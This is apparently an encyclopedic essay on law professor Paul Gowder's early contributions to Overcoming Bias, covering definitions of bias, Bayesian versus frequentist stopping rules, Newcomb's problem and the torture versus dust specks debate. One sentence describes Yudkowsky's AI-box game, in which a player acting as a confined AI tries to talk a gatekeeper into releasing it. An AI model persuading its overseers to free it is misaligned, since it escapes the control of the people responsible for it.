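# Paul Gowder on Overcoming Bias before LessWrong: bias, rationality, ethics and law

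## Gowder and the early Overcoming Bias

Paul Gowder is a professor of law at Northwestern University who works on the rule of law and democratic theory. Years before he earned his doctorate, he was among the first contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog, started in November 2006, about human error and how to correct it. The economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of the blog. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial content of LessWrong, the discussion site of what is now called the rationality community. Gowder mostly commented on Yudkowsky's posts. He wrote about statistics, decision theory, ethics and political philosophy, and he disagreed more often than he agreed.

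### The blog and its contributors

Hanson, who taught at George Mason University, put up the first post, *How To Join*, on 20 November 2006. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, backed the blog. Its founding statement, which is still on the site, describes two problems. Overconfidence and wishful thinking distort people's beliefs, and people tend to believe that they have already noticed and corrected the distortion. Contributors were to write about common patterns of self-deception, statistical and computational tools, and social institutions that might discourage bias. The last topic allowed for a good deal of politics and law, and within a month the blog had posts on paternalism, the political leanings of academics and law as "no-bias theatre".

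Anyone could comment on most posts, but the editors chose the contributors and moderated what they wrote. Applicants sent Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay on the blog's subject, published anywhere. Hanson wanted a cross between a group blog and a conversation among experts, and in a note to the writers, *Contributors*, he asked them to make half their posts accessible to a wide audience and to keep to a screenful of text or less. He added that a group's commitment to overcoming bias would look suspect if it talked only in generalities and rarely grappled with specific biases and hard cases.

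A notice from the blog's first week, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), named five founders: Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey. (Transhumanists favour using technology to change the human condition.) Others soon joined them. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces a list of 21 contributors from one of the blog's earliest snapshots. It includes Gowder, the philosophers Michael Huemer and Guy Kahane, and the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz.

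The blog eventually had a few dozen authors, according to Overcoming Bias' *About*, though Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky wrote few of the early ones. LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias*, a wiki page that indexes the early posts, lists 48 entries between 20 November and 14 December 2006, of which Hanson wrote 24, Finney nine, Yudkowsky five and Gowder one. When Gowder joined, the blog was still Hanson's, with a changing group of academics and amateurs contributing, and Yudkowsky had not yet written the long sequences of essays for which people now remember him.

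### Three definitions of bias

Within a week, the contributors were disagreeing about what counted as bias. Bostrom offered the first definition on 25 November, describing a bias as a non-rational factor that systematically pushes a person's beliefs about a subject in one direction. This is similar to the usage in statistics, where bias is error with a consistent direction and random error is called noise or variance. Bostrom's definition also excludes good evidence that pushes beliefs in one direction, because such evidence is a rational factor.

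Hanson replied the next day that the word might have a broader technical meaning, but he thought it better for the blog's purposes to understand bias as "cheaply avoidable error". This definition depends on how easily an error can be avoided, and no longer on its direction. Two days later he applied a similarly strict standard to the economist Bryan Caplan. Hanson thought Caplan's work on irrational voters identified correlated errors rather than biases, so he evidently did not consider an error a bias just because many people shared it.

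Yudkowsky, also on 26 November, doubted that a definition was the right place to begin. A bias is an obstacle to knowing the truth, he wrote, but not every obstacle is a bias. He thought people would do better to identify biases from observed patterns of error, because there are so many ways to be wrong. In the book version of his post, on the site Read the Sequences, he reasons that only a tiny share of possible beliefs are true, so being wrong is the ordinary condition and being right needs explaining. On this view, starting with what bias is puts the questions in the wrong order, because it treats error as a special state with a single nature.

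One of Hanson's own examples shows the differences. On 24 November he had written about students who admit to cheating, lying and theft, 75% of whom still think they are more ethical than their peers. By Bostrom's definition, this is a bias if something other than evidence, perhaps vanity, raises their self-ratings. Hanson would need to know whether the students could easily correct their estimates, for instance by assuming that they are about average. Yudkowsky could start from the pattern itself and look for its cause later. A student whose self-ratings are far off, but too low as often as too high, would not be biased by Bostrom's definition but would be by Hanson's, provided that a little care would have fixed the problem.

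All three definitions have problems. Bostrom's requires a prior view of which influences on belief are rational, which is often what is in dispute. Hanson's is the most useful to someone deciding what to work on, but oddly, it allows an old error to become a bias when someone invents an easy remedy. Yudkowsky's gives no way to tell in advance whether a new kind of mistake counts as a bias. The treatment of random error mattered most for Gowder. His defence of bias appeared two days after Hanson's and Yudkowsky's posts, and its first example was a creature that occasionally picks its beliefs at random.

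### Gowder's training and later career

Leiter Reports' *Paul Gowder has a blog…* (2008), a short notice on a widely read philosophy blog dated 18 July, is the best evidence of what Gowder was doing in these years. It describes him as a correspondent of some years who was "making the transition from law study to grad school", and suggests that readers might have advice for him. He has a law degree from Harvard and a doctorate in political science from Stanford. Institute for Advanced Study's *Paul Gowder* dates the doctorate to 2012, three years after Yudkowsky left Overcoming Bias, so Gowder was not a professor when he kept telling Yudkowsky to read the literature. He also practised as a civil rights and legal aid lawyer for clients who had suffered police misconduct, predatory lending, unlawful eviction and domestic violence, though Northwestern Pritzker School of Law's *Paul A. Gowder*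 does not date this work.

He taught at the University of Iowa from 2012, spent 2014–15 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and moved in 2020 to Northwestern, where he now holds the Frederic P. Vose chair. He has published three books: *The Rule of Law in the Real World* (2016), *The Rule of Law in the United States* (2021) and *The Networked Leviathan* (2023), the last on how to govern internet platforms. In Northwestern Law's interview *A Conversation with Paul Gowder*, he summarised the first book as arguing that the moral point of the rule of law is equality, whereas most scholars have taken it to be individual liberty.

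### The move to LessWrong

By late 2008 the balance of contributors to the blog had shifted. When Yudkowsky asked readers on 17 November what should become of it, in *Whither OB*, one of them described Overcoming Bias as the "Robin and Eliezer show" with occasional guest hosts. Many readers said that they could not keep up with daily posts and would happily take one a week. They disagreed about whether to open the blog to the public. Some wanted a forum where beginners could ask what a prior was, and others warned that it could end up like Digg, a site on which users voted links up and down. Yudkowsky noted in favour of openness that a reader, Kai Chang, had written the blog's most popular post so far, about a professor who slipped one false statement into each lecture.

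Those who wanted a more open site prevailed. Somebody registered the lesswrong.com domain on 10 December 2008, and in January Yudkowsky announced a site built on Reddit's source code. Readers would vote on all posts, and the editors would promote the best ones to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the new site's front page. When a test version of LessWrong went live on 26 February 2009, Yudkowsky reported that he, Hanson and Bostrom had already revised some of their plans for how the two sites would fit together. Posting opened to users on 5 March. Yudkowsky's old essays went to LessWrong as seed material, and Overcoming Bias instead became Hanson's personal blog, though Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman wrote alongside him for a period from 2012 to 2013.

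### What survives of Gowder's writing

When Yudkowsky's posts moved to LessWrong, Gowder's comments on them moved too, and they now appear under two user names, Paul_Gowder and Paul_Gowder2. The posts Gowder wrote as a contributor stayed in the Overcoming Bias archive. The Paul_Gowder profile page has the line "has not written any posts yet", which is true of LessWrong but misleads readers into thinking he only ever commented.

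He wrote at least one. The confirmed list is short:

- *(In)cautious defense of bias*, 28 November 2006. (The archive's copy has garbled the brackets in the title.)

Gowder wrote at least one post, and the true number is probably a little higher. When a commenter attacked the piece, he answered that he had meant it only as a thin sketch, and that if it wasn't productive he would break it up "over the next week or so" and elaborate each point. The wiki's index, which stops at 14 December, lists no such instalment. Later hints come from the dispute over dust specks and torture, which ran into January 2008. In the comments collected under *All of Paul_Gowder's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that he would have to write "another of my own posts on this (hadn't I already?)". He also told Yudkowsky that he had written and saved a further response and asked him to approve it, and in another comment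 he pointed him to "The Post That Is To Come". Since the editors moderated contributors' posts, the request for approval suggests that a draft was awaiting review. But Gowder gave no title in any of these remarks, and in one of them he allowed that the post "might be never".

The comments are far more numerous. Those from the first account include most of his sustained arguments, on Bayesian and frequentist statistics, Newcomb's problem, adding up harms, procedural fairness and moral progress. Those from the second are shorter and often lighter. Few of the comments are self-contained, because Gowder was nearly always replying to something. A comment that looks abrupt on the account page can make sense under the post that prompted it.

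### Among the regulars

Gowder's usual complaint was that the blog took up philosophical questions without noticing that philosophers had already worked on them. When Yudkowsky discussed games that two players repeat a fixed number of times, in which both should defect from the first round according to the standard analysis, Gowder told him that this reasoning had "come under some fire" and supplied nine references, including work by Robert Aumann and Robert Stalnaker. When Yudkowsky contrasted philosophers with scientists, Gowder opened his reply with a groan. He wrote that he knew philosophers whose work looked a lot like mathematics, others who were trying to run experiments, and scientists who made vague verbal arguments. He suspected that the real distinction was between knowledge that depends on experience and knowledge that does not, and that the label "philosophy" had been attached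 to the wrong side.

Gowder's other objections were smaller and more technical. In a discussion of definitions, he wished Yudkowsky had said what a definition by properties can do that a definition by pointing at examples cannot. He asked how anyone could deduce anything from a set of examples. He also thought pointing communicates badly, since he might call two of his shirts purple while someone else called one of them mauve.

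Gowder also did not share the blog's enthusiasm for prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. At least five of the blog's first 48 posts were about these markets, a long-standing interest of Hanson's. Gowder thought that both he and the markets forecast badly, and asked whether someone in that position could gain, on average, by betting. He doubted that he would stake $250 to win $10. His "cash-free prediction" was Obama by two points. He then posted a correction because he had written "expected utility" where he meant "expected value", which ignores a person's attitude to risk.

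The tone stayed friendly, if not always gentle. Gowder once told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky sometimes made him think the answer to the problem of safe AI was a law imposing death by torture on anyone who tried to build a strong AI. In another comment, collected in *All of Paul_Gowder2's Comments + Replies*, he called Yudkowsky's projects wrongheaded but added, "I still think you're an awesome guy." When Yudkowsky, who had no degree, wrote that he would like some professor to let him simply write and defend a thesis in analytic philosophy, Gowder suggested trying Oxford or Cambridge.

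Yudkowsky took Gowder's criticism seriously enough to answer it in a full post, *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008), during the dust-speck dispute. Few commenters received a post in reply. It names Gowder near the start and responds to his charge that Yudkowsky had relied on utilitarian intuitions without arguing for them. Yudkowsky also complained that Gowder had not said what he meant by "utilitarianism", and listed seven possible meanings.

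Gowder was also interested in the group's activities outside the blog. He replied to one meetup invitation that it sounded fun enough for him to drop by, and in an attendance poll he chose "maybe" because there was no option for people who would come late. He twice volunteered as gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's AI-box game, in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to talk the gatekeeper into releasing it. He offered to risk up to $50 at 5 to 1, and later up to $100 at 10 to 1.

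## Useful bias, Bayesian statistics and Newcomb's problem

Eight days after Overcoming Bias opened, Gowder posted *(In)cautious defense of bias* there, asking how committed people should be to getting rid of bias. He speculated about four ways error might do some good, some of which are more convincing than others.

### Random beliefs and noise

Gowder began by arguing that the methods people have limit the truths they can reach. In Socrates' time nobody had probability theory, game theory or the theory of evolution, so even the best reasoner alive could not have discovered some truths, and some are presumably out of reach now. Yet current methods are stable, because they work well and nobody seriously disputes their central ideas. He compared a society's best current beliefs to an evolutionarily stable strategy, a term from biology for a way of behaving that no rare mutant can displace.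 As long as everyone follows the accepted methods, the accepted beliefs beat all others, including true ones that the methods cannot reach.

He then imagined a creature that picks its beliefs at random 0.001% of the time. It may occasionally pick one of the unreachable truths. If that belief also helps its holder to survive or to rise socially, natural selection may spread it without anyone having justified it.

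A commenter, whose name the archive has lost, objected to calling this bias. The commenter, a professed follower of the physicist and Bayesian E. T. Jaynes, called random choice a paradigm case of variance. Statisticians separate the two with an exact formula:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the average estimate minus the true value, and variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Suppose the true value is 100 and everyone estimates 90. The bias is −10, the variance is zero and the mean squared error is 100. If half the people instead estimate 85 and the other half 95, the bias is still −10, but the variance is 25 and the mean squared error rises to 125, even though half the people are now closer to the truth. Averaging many independent estimates removes the variance but not the bias.

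The commenter was right, or nearly right, about the example. Random picks that scatter evenly around the truth add only variance, while picks that centre somewhere else would also add a little bias. But whether the error is called bias or variance makes little difference. Gowder himself called it random error, or "noise", in his summary at the top of the post, and someone who wants accurate beliefs would normally want to remove noise as well.

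The commenter's other objections are stronger. Lottery tickets also have a non-zero chance of paying off. False beliefs vastly outnumber true ones, so a random generator will produce mostly gibberish. Selection favours beliefs that lead to more offspring, whether or not they are true. Children do not copy their parents' beliefs exactly, so a lucky discovery may die with the person who made it. Even if the method worked, a census of what people believe and how many children they have would find the useful beliefs much sooner than thousands of generations of selection.

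Gowder's argument still supports exploration. Some computer search methods make random jumps to avoid getting stuck on a solution that is only the best of those nearby, which is roughly the problem Gowder described. But these programs evaluate a candidate before settling on it. A person can likewise test an unlikely hypothesis without believing it, whereas Gowder's creature believes it straight away.

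He gave a better example of useful randomness in a later comment from the Paul_Gowder account, where he told Jaynes not to generalise beyond statistics and cited mixed-strategy equilibria in game theory. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any predictable pattern, so a player facing a skilled opponent does well to choose at random. The player can choose moves at random and still have entirely accurate beliefs about the game.

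### One error against another

Gowder next suggested that one false idea might break the hold of another and so help people reach the truth. He illustrated this with a history he said he had just invented, with no idea whether it was true. In it, the Catholic Church suppressed dissent, and Luther challenged it out of a bias of his own (Gowder assumed for the sake of argument that religion is always a product of bias). The resulting conflict weakened social control enough to make room for the Enlightenment. Rational argument alone might not have managed this, because the Protestant story appealed to people who still wanted a religion. Gowder asked readers for proper scholarship on the subject.

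An invented story can show only that a new error might weaken an old one. That is possible, but conflicting dogmas can also entrench each other, and the Reformation also brought long religious wars. To use the argument in advance, someone would have to know which new error will weaken an old one without replacing it. Anyone who knew that would probably know enough to argue for the truth directly, though Gowder could reply that a direct argument might persuade nobody.

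Six days later, Hanson published a related but neater idea in *Seen vs. Unseen Biases*, which LessWrong's index summarises. He pointed out that a bias people can see may be cancelling one they cannot. If vanity pushes an estimate 10 points too high and caution pushes it 7 points too low, the estimate is off by 3. Correcting only the caution would leave it off by 10. Hanson warned readers not to use this as an excuse. His point is about errors that offset each other in a single judgment, whereas Gowder's is about power, with truth spreading because no one party can suppress it any longer.

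The subject came up again in March 2007, when another contributor, Adrian Tschoegl, wrote a post called *Useful bias*. In a later comment on the economics site Econlib, he described the idea as perhaps heretical and defined it as deliberately introducing an error to solve a problem. For example, someone might set a watch five minutes fast, accepting a small error in a known direction to avoid sometimes being late.

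A week after Tschoegl's post, Yudkowsky's *Useful Statistical Biases* (2007) explained when statisticians make a similar trade. A regression predicts one quantity, such as a car's fuel consumption, by giving weights to others, such as its mass and engine size. A regularised regression keeps the weights small. This biases it, because it ignores some real evidence along with the noise, but its results vary less between samples and it often predicts new cases better. Yudkowsky denied that this makes cognitive biases useful. A statistician who accepts a bias does not reliably know its size and direction, or would subtract it. Psychologists often know the direction of a cognitive bias, so people can correct for it.

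This is a good reply to anyone who defends overconfidence as a kind of regularisation. It does not apply to Gowder's Reformation story or his remaining two arguments, because the benefits he had in mind come from how other people respond to an error.

### Self-fulfilling beliefs and Mill

Some beliefs are false now but would become true if enough people held them. Gowder asked whether society should encourage such a belief if everyone would be better off once it became true, including the people first tricked into believing it. His example was the belief that people are generally altruistic. He saw this as a collective action problem because no individual gains by being the first to expect altruism, though everyone would gain if they all did.

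Whether this works depends on why people fail to cooperate. Suppose each person will cooperate if they expect at least 60% of the others to, but only 30% do at present. The belief that most people cooperate is then false, but if everyone held it, everyone would cooperate, which would make the belief true and leave nobody with a reason to stop. If instead each person does better by cheating whatever the others do, a selfish person who believes that others are altruistic will expect to gain by cheating them, and the belief will not stay true for long unless it also changes what people want.

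Even in the favourable case, people may not need to believe anything false. "If enough of us cooperate, we will all benefit" is true, and a credible public promise can sometimes persuade people to cooperate on that basis. Deception might be quicker, but people who discover they were tricked into trusting may trust less afterwards, a drawback Gowder did not discuss. Still, this is his most persuasive argument, because the error can disappear once it has led people to cooperate.

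He took the last one from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that a state should not censor an opinion even if it is certain the opinion is false, because people understand the true view better when they have to answer false ones. Gowder wondered whether society might similarly need someone who systematically misapplies conditional probability, so that everyone else could learn by refuting them.

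Mill gives him some support, because Mill thought it important to hear arguments from people who really believe them, and a teacher playing devil's advocate may not be enough. But Mill was arguing against the use of force, so his argument is a good reason to let people be wrong in public and only a weak reason to want them to be wrong. The blog hoped to persuade people out of their mistakes, which leaves them free to go on making them. Students are also unlikely to run out of mistaken people to refute, and meanwhile a doctor who misapplies conditional probability will misread test results.

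### Stopping rules

In January 2008 Gowder returned to questions of method, this time in statistics. Yudkowsky's *Beautiful Probability* (2008) discussed an example from Jaynes in which two medical researchers test the same treatment. One plans to stop after 100 patients. The other has staked his reputation on the treatment and will stop only when the data show a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both stop at 100 patients, with 70 cures. Yudkowsky held that the two results are equally good evidence. Frequentist methods can treat them differently, and he thought it absurd that the strength of the same evidence should depend on a researcher's private intentions.

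The Bayesian calculation assumes that each patient's outcome is independent of the rest. If the true cure rate is θ, any particular sequence of 70 cures and 30 failures has probability θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰. For the researcher with the fixed sample, the cures could have come in any order, so the probability of the total is this figure multiplied by the number of possible orders. For the other researcher, only the orders that would not have ended the trial earlier count, so the multiplier is smaller. Neither multiplier depends on θ, so each cancels when Bayes' rule compares how probable the data are under rival hypotheses. Both trials therefore favour a cure rate of 70% over one of 60% by about 8.7 to 1.

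A p-value, by contrast, depends on the stopping rule. It is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some default hypothesis is true, and the stopping rule determines which other results were possible. Suppose a coin gives nine heads and three tails, with the third tail on the last toss. If the plan was to toss it 12 times, a fair coin would give nine or more heads with probability 299/4096, or 7.3%. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, a fair coin would need 12 or more tosses with probability 67/2048, or 3.3%. By the usual 5% standard, the same 12 tosses are significant only under the second plan.

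Frequentists accept this because someone who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every toss, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, will eventually reject a true hypothesis if the tossing can go on indefinitely. Bayesians have a different safeguard. However long the experiment runs, the chance that the data will ever favour a given false hypothesis over the true one by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20. But this limit holds only if the researcher specifies the false hypothesis beforehand. Choosing it after looking at the data makes impressive ratios much easier to get.

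When he joined the argument, Gowder was a reluctant frequentist, mainly because priors, the probabilities a Bayesian starts from before seeing the data, made him nervous. He thought the example was convincing only because it was artificial, doubted that real frequentists would reach different conclusions, and asked how the mathematics would change. He withdrew the question after reading the relevant part of Jaynes's paper, but still denied that a practising frequentist would treat the number of patients as the random quantity. He also asked what experimenter with such a quirky plan would reveal it.

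He was too quick here, because Jaynes's example exaggerates an ordinary practice. Medical researchers often plan to look at their data partway through a trial and stop early if the results are clear. They write this rule into the protocol, and frequentist statisticians adjust the calculation for it.

Gowder's other point was sounder. Following the commenter Benquo, he argued that such a stopping rule should make people doubt whether the researcher had drawn a random sample or otherwise behaved properly. A Bayesian can agree, because Jaynes stipulated that neither researcher would falsify data, and nobody can be sure of that in real life. Other commenters worried about researchers who never reach 60% and never publish. If there might be many of them, their failure to publish is also evidence, and a reader who ignores it will overestimate the treatment. *A Look Inside a Frequentist* (2025),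 a LessWrong post, defends frequentist habits on similar grounds, as training in asking how somebody produced the numbers.

A commenter called Cyan referred Gowder to David MacKay's textbook on information theory and inference. Gowder found it slightly more convincing than Jaynes but suspected another straw man. He said a good researcher in MacKay's medical example would use a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. He added that the researcher could also check the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, and estimate the effect's size with a regression. He admitted that MacKay's coin-tossing example looked persuasive, but reserved judgment until a better statistician could give him the frequentist reply.

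Cyan accepted these corrections but argued from them that frequentists cannot claim to be the less subjective party, because only training and subjective experience can guide their choice among so many tools. After 23 hours of thought, by his count, Gowder wrote that Cyan had convinced him that the frequentist approach "has worrisome elements of subjectivity too", though he was still not comfortable with priors.

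It was a limited and reasonable concession. Choosing a test after seeing the data is a source of error, but a researcher can fix the choice beforehand. A Bayesian can publish the prior and show how the answer changes under others. Whether the stopping rule should matter is a separate question, which depends on whether one accepts the likelihood principle, the view that all the evidence in the data lies in the likelihoods. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a later critique, lists the principle among three common arguments for Bayesian reasoning. Frequentists who care about long-run error rates do not accept the principle, and Gowder and Cyan never argued about it directly.

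### Priors and certainty

Gowder explained in another comment that he objected to priors people had simply made up, which he compared to a marble bouncing about in the brain. He was not demanding that some authority certify a prior. He also challenged Yudkowsky to find an experimental test of Bayes' rule, or to give a principle for judging the results that did not assume the answer. The rule needs no such test as mathematics, since it follows from the definition of conditional probability, but the challenge has some force against the claim that people's degrees of belief ought to obey it. Yudkowsky relied mainly on Cox's theorem, which shows that any numerical measure of uncertainty meeting certain conditions must follow the rules of probability. This argument about consistency persuades only people who accept the conditions.

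The two also disagreed about certainty. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody should assign a probability of exactly 1 to anything, because no later evidence could then change their mind. Gowder offered the law of non-contradiction as a counterexample, which holds that a statement and its denial are never both true. Anyone who denies it can prove anything, he said, at least in ordinary logic. He added Descartes' point that something must be having this thought. He also argued that the probability of A given A is surely 1, and so is the probability of B given both A and "if A then B". He hoped to use this to establish certainty in the conclusions of sound arguments.

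That last step fails, because a person can be certain that a conclusion follows and still doubt the premises. His logical example is better, since the standard axioms do give the law of non-contradiction a probability of 1. Yudkowsky's worry makes most sense if it is about fallible people, who can mistake a false statement for a law of logic, whereas the axioms describe a reasoner who never makes that mistake.

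### Newcomb's problem

On 31 January 2008 Yudkowsky posted *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Yudkowsky's version, a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of a person and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The person may take both boxes or only box B. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Omega has been right in all 100 cases so far.

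One-boxers, who would take only box B, point out that people who do so end up rich. Two-boxers answer that Omega has already gone, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty.

Gowder apologised for not knowing the literature and offered a way to dissolve the problem. He reasoned that if Omega can predict the choice, either the choice is already completely determined or it is not determined but has an effect backwards in time. In the first case, practical reasoning is pointless and the person may as well stop worrying. In the second, the person should take only box B for ordinary reasons, because doing so brings about the million.

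He was right about backward causation. Even a two-boxer would take one box if that choice caused the money to be there, since two-boxers rely on the contents being beyond anyone's influence.

His treatment of the determined choice is less convincing. A choice can be determined and still depend on the reasoning that leads to it. A chess program is deterministic, for example, but it would play a different move if it didn't search. Other commenters pressed Gowder on this, and one, called Unknown, asked whether he would jump off a cliff if he learned that his future was fixed. Gowder called the question idle. He answered that people care about rationality because they expect it to help them decide what to do, and that it cannot help if they will do the same thing regardless. When others replied that deliberation is itself one of the causes of the action, he said that if the deliberation is unavoidable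 too, there is no point in asking whether we ought to care about it.

As he said, he could repeat that answer at every level. But the answer is too broad, because if everything is determined, it applies equally to deciding whether to see a doctor, and Newcomb's problem is no longer special. Some philosophers have nevertheless defended a similar conclusion. *Against Newcomb* (2025), an essay that draws on the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, argues that on one reading of the problem there is no decision to make, and so no rational strategy.

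### A merely good predictor

Gowder's two possibilities also omit a forecaster who predicts well, but not perfectly, by studying a person's character. Such a forecaster needs neither a fixed future nor backward causation. *The Philosopher's Paradox*, a paper on how to choose coherently in Newcomb's problem, uses a game-show predictor called Cassandra who is right 99% of the time, though the problem requires far less accuracy.

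Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, and suppose that it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The expected winnings, given each choice, are:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever p is above 50.05%. At 60% accuracy a one-boxer can expect $600,000 and a two-boxer $401,000. At 99% the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. An old friend could probably predict someone's choice with 60% accuracy, and nobody would conclude from this that practical reason is meaningless or that time runs backwards. Gowder's argument therefore applies at most to a perfect predictor, and the puzzle still arises with an imperfect one.

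Two-boxers accept the arithmetic but deny that it should guide the choice. It reflects what a choice indicates about box B, and they think a rational person should instead consider what the choice will cause. Let q be the probability that box B is full, given everything that happened before the choice. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. On this view, taking one box to get the million is like avoiding an activity that tends to accompany a disease but does not cause it. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky quoted at length, imagined a two-boxer named Rachel who wishes she were the type of person who refuses the $1,000. Given that she is not, she still thinks she was right to take it, because it was the most she could have got.

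Yudkowsky replied that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice. He argued that Omega pays anyone who takes one box, whatever their reasons, so it does not reward bad reasoning. He conceded that this argument was not conclusive, and said he had worked out his own decision theory but wrote too slowly to publish it. Both sides agree that people who can bind themselves before Omega makes its prediction should commit to taking one box, because the commitment causes Omega to put the million in that box.

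## Torture, dust specks and adding up harms

Gowder's longest dispute with Yudkowsky began with a thought experiment. On 30 October 2007, in *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Yudkowsky asked readers to choose between fifty years of horrible torture for one person and a speck of dust in the eye for each of 3^^^3 people. The speck is barely noticeable and causes no further harm, such as a car crash. Hanson thought the answer was obviously torture, while Gowder thought it was obviously the specks. Yudkowsky withheld his view at first but later said he agreed with Hanson.

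The number comes from a notation in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each one the exponent of the three below it

Even a tower of four threes equals a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. Yudkowsky later explained, in the comments under *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, that he had wanted a number so large that the arithmetic would be unnecessary. If each speck does some fixed amount of harm, and harms to different people add up, the specks are worse than the torture whatever the exact figures.

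### Three assumptions

Gowder first gave a short answer. Torture is wicked, he wrote, and the suffering it causes seems worse in kind than the suffering from any number of specks. He followed this with a longer and crosser comment, which told Hanson that moral philosophers had some relevant expertise. The torture answer, he said, depends on three claims:

1. People can add up pleasure and pain without difficulty across times, places and individuals.
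2. All pleasures and pains lie on one scale, so that enough of any one of them will equal or exceed a given amount of any other.
3. Morality requires choosing the world with more pleasure and less pain.

He thought that a good Bayesian should doubt all three claims, because philosophers hotly contested each one and almost nobody who had considered the matter accepted them all.

A commenter who had studied moral philosophy for many years replied that plenty of professionals would side with Hanson. The commenter also pointed out that a chain of small comparisons can lead to the torture answer without any theory of what pain is or how to add it. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) names three philosophers without utilitarian sympathies who accept the conclusion, including Michael Huemer, an early contributor to Overcoming Bias.

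The third claim raises a separate issue, because someone might agree that the specks are the worse outcome and still refuse to torture anybody, believing that some acts are wrong whatever they prevent. One reader asked Yudkowsky whether he would really pick up the blowtorch. That is a fair question about what a person may do, but it does not settle which outcome is worse.

### Slaps, piercings and stubbed toes

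Gowder mainly objected to the first claim. He wrote that slapping a hundred people once each is a series of slaps, whereas slapping one person a hundred times is a beating.

The two cases differ, but people who add up harms can explain why. The fiftieth slap lands on someone who is already hurt and frightened, so it does more damage than the first. The beating is then worse than a hundred separate slaps, and perhaps worse than a million, but some number of separate slaps would still be as bad. To conclude that no number would, Gowder needed the further premise that harms to different people do not combine, because nobody experiences the total. A commenter under *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* defended this premise in 2026, writing that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are isolated events that never meet. But torturing two people is surely worse than torturing one, even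 though nobody experiences the total.

Other people asked Gowder about smaller harms. He did not think that any number of specks, spread over many people, could equal one stubbed toe, though a speck every tenth of a second in one person's eye might eventually equal one. He said that some number of involuntary nipple piercings would add up to fifty years of torture, even if that number was more people than the Earth could support. He wondered why his intuition was different in that case.

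These answers are hard to reconcile with the argument about slaps. A million people pierced once each are as separate as a million people with specks in their eyes, so if separateness prevents specks from adding up, it should also prevent piercings from adding up. If piercings do add up, specks must differ from them in some other way. The word "unwilling" may explain the difference, since a forced piercing violates someone's body, as torture does, and a speck of dust does not. This may be a better explanation than what philosophers call limited aggregation, the position that trivial harms cannot count against a serious one, because Gowder would not let specks equal even a stubbed toe, which is not very serious. It would make his answers consistent, but he would have to give up the argument about distribution, which he had called his big objection from a utilitarian perspective. He also admitted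 that he might have answered differently if he had never heard of the dust specks, and doubted that anyone has well-developed intuitions about such things.

### How little adding is enough

Another commenter took up Gowder's first claim and argued that "without difficulty" asks for far too much. Very weak aggregation is sufficient. Suppose that the total harm grows only as the hundredth root of the number of people:

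harm of N specks = N^(1/100) × harm of one speck

It then takes 2^100 people, about 10^30, to make the total twice as bad as a single speck. Suppose also that fifty years of torture is 10^12 times as bad as one speck. The specks are as bad as the torture when N^(1/100) = 10^12, or N = 10^1200. That number has 1,201 digits, which makes it far smaller than even the tower of four threes.

The reply works against anyone who thinks that harms add up slowly but without limit, but it fails if there is a limit. Suppose N specks do 10N/(N + 9) units of harm, so that one speck does 1 unit. The total keeps rising as specks are added but never reaches 10, so no number of specks can match a torture that does 10,000 units of harm.

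Several readers defended a limit of this kind, and others pointed out problems with it. After a million specks, the next one would add less than a ten-billionth of a unit, though its victim feels the same as the first victim did. The harm of a speck would also depend on how many specks there are in distant galaxies, which nobody knows.

Unknown, the commenter who had pressed Gowder about determinism, found another problem. If specks have a limit, other harms presumably do too, with higher limits for worse harms. Somewhere between specks and torture, two nearly identical harms must then have limits on either side of 10,000 units. Unknown imagined a stubbed toe that hurts for 3.27 seconds and one that hurts for 3.28. Enough of the 3.28-second stubs would be worse than the torture, but no number of the 3.27-second ones would be. This is odd, though less drastic than it sounds, because the two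 limits might differ by a tiny fraction of a unit.

A strict ranking escapes the reply more simply, by putting torture in a higher class than specks, so that any amount of torture outweighs any number of specks. Yudkowsky objected that the lower class would then never affect a decision. Nearly everything people do slightly changes the chance that something terrible will happen, and under a strict ranking that change would always determine the decision. He credited the computer scientist Peter Norvig with the comparison that if Isaac Asimov's fictional robots gave absolute priority to protecting humans, no one would ever see them act on their other laws. A strict ranking also needs a sharp boundary between the classes, and in this case the harms on either side of it differ enormously in importance.

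### Gowder's two posts

Gowder set out his case at greater length in two posts on Overcoming Bias. The archived copies have no byline, but a commenter on the first mentions "Paul's question", the second is explicitly a follow-up to the first, and Yudkowsky attributed the second's argument to Gowder. Including his defence of bias, Gowder wrote at least three posts for the site.

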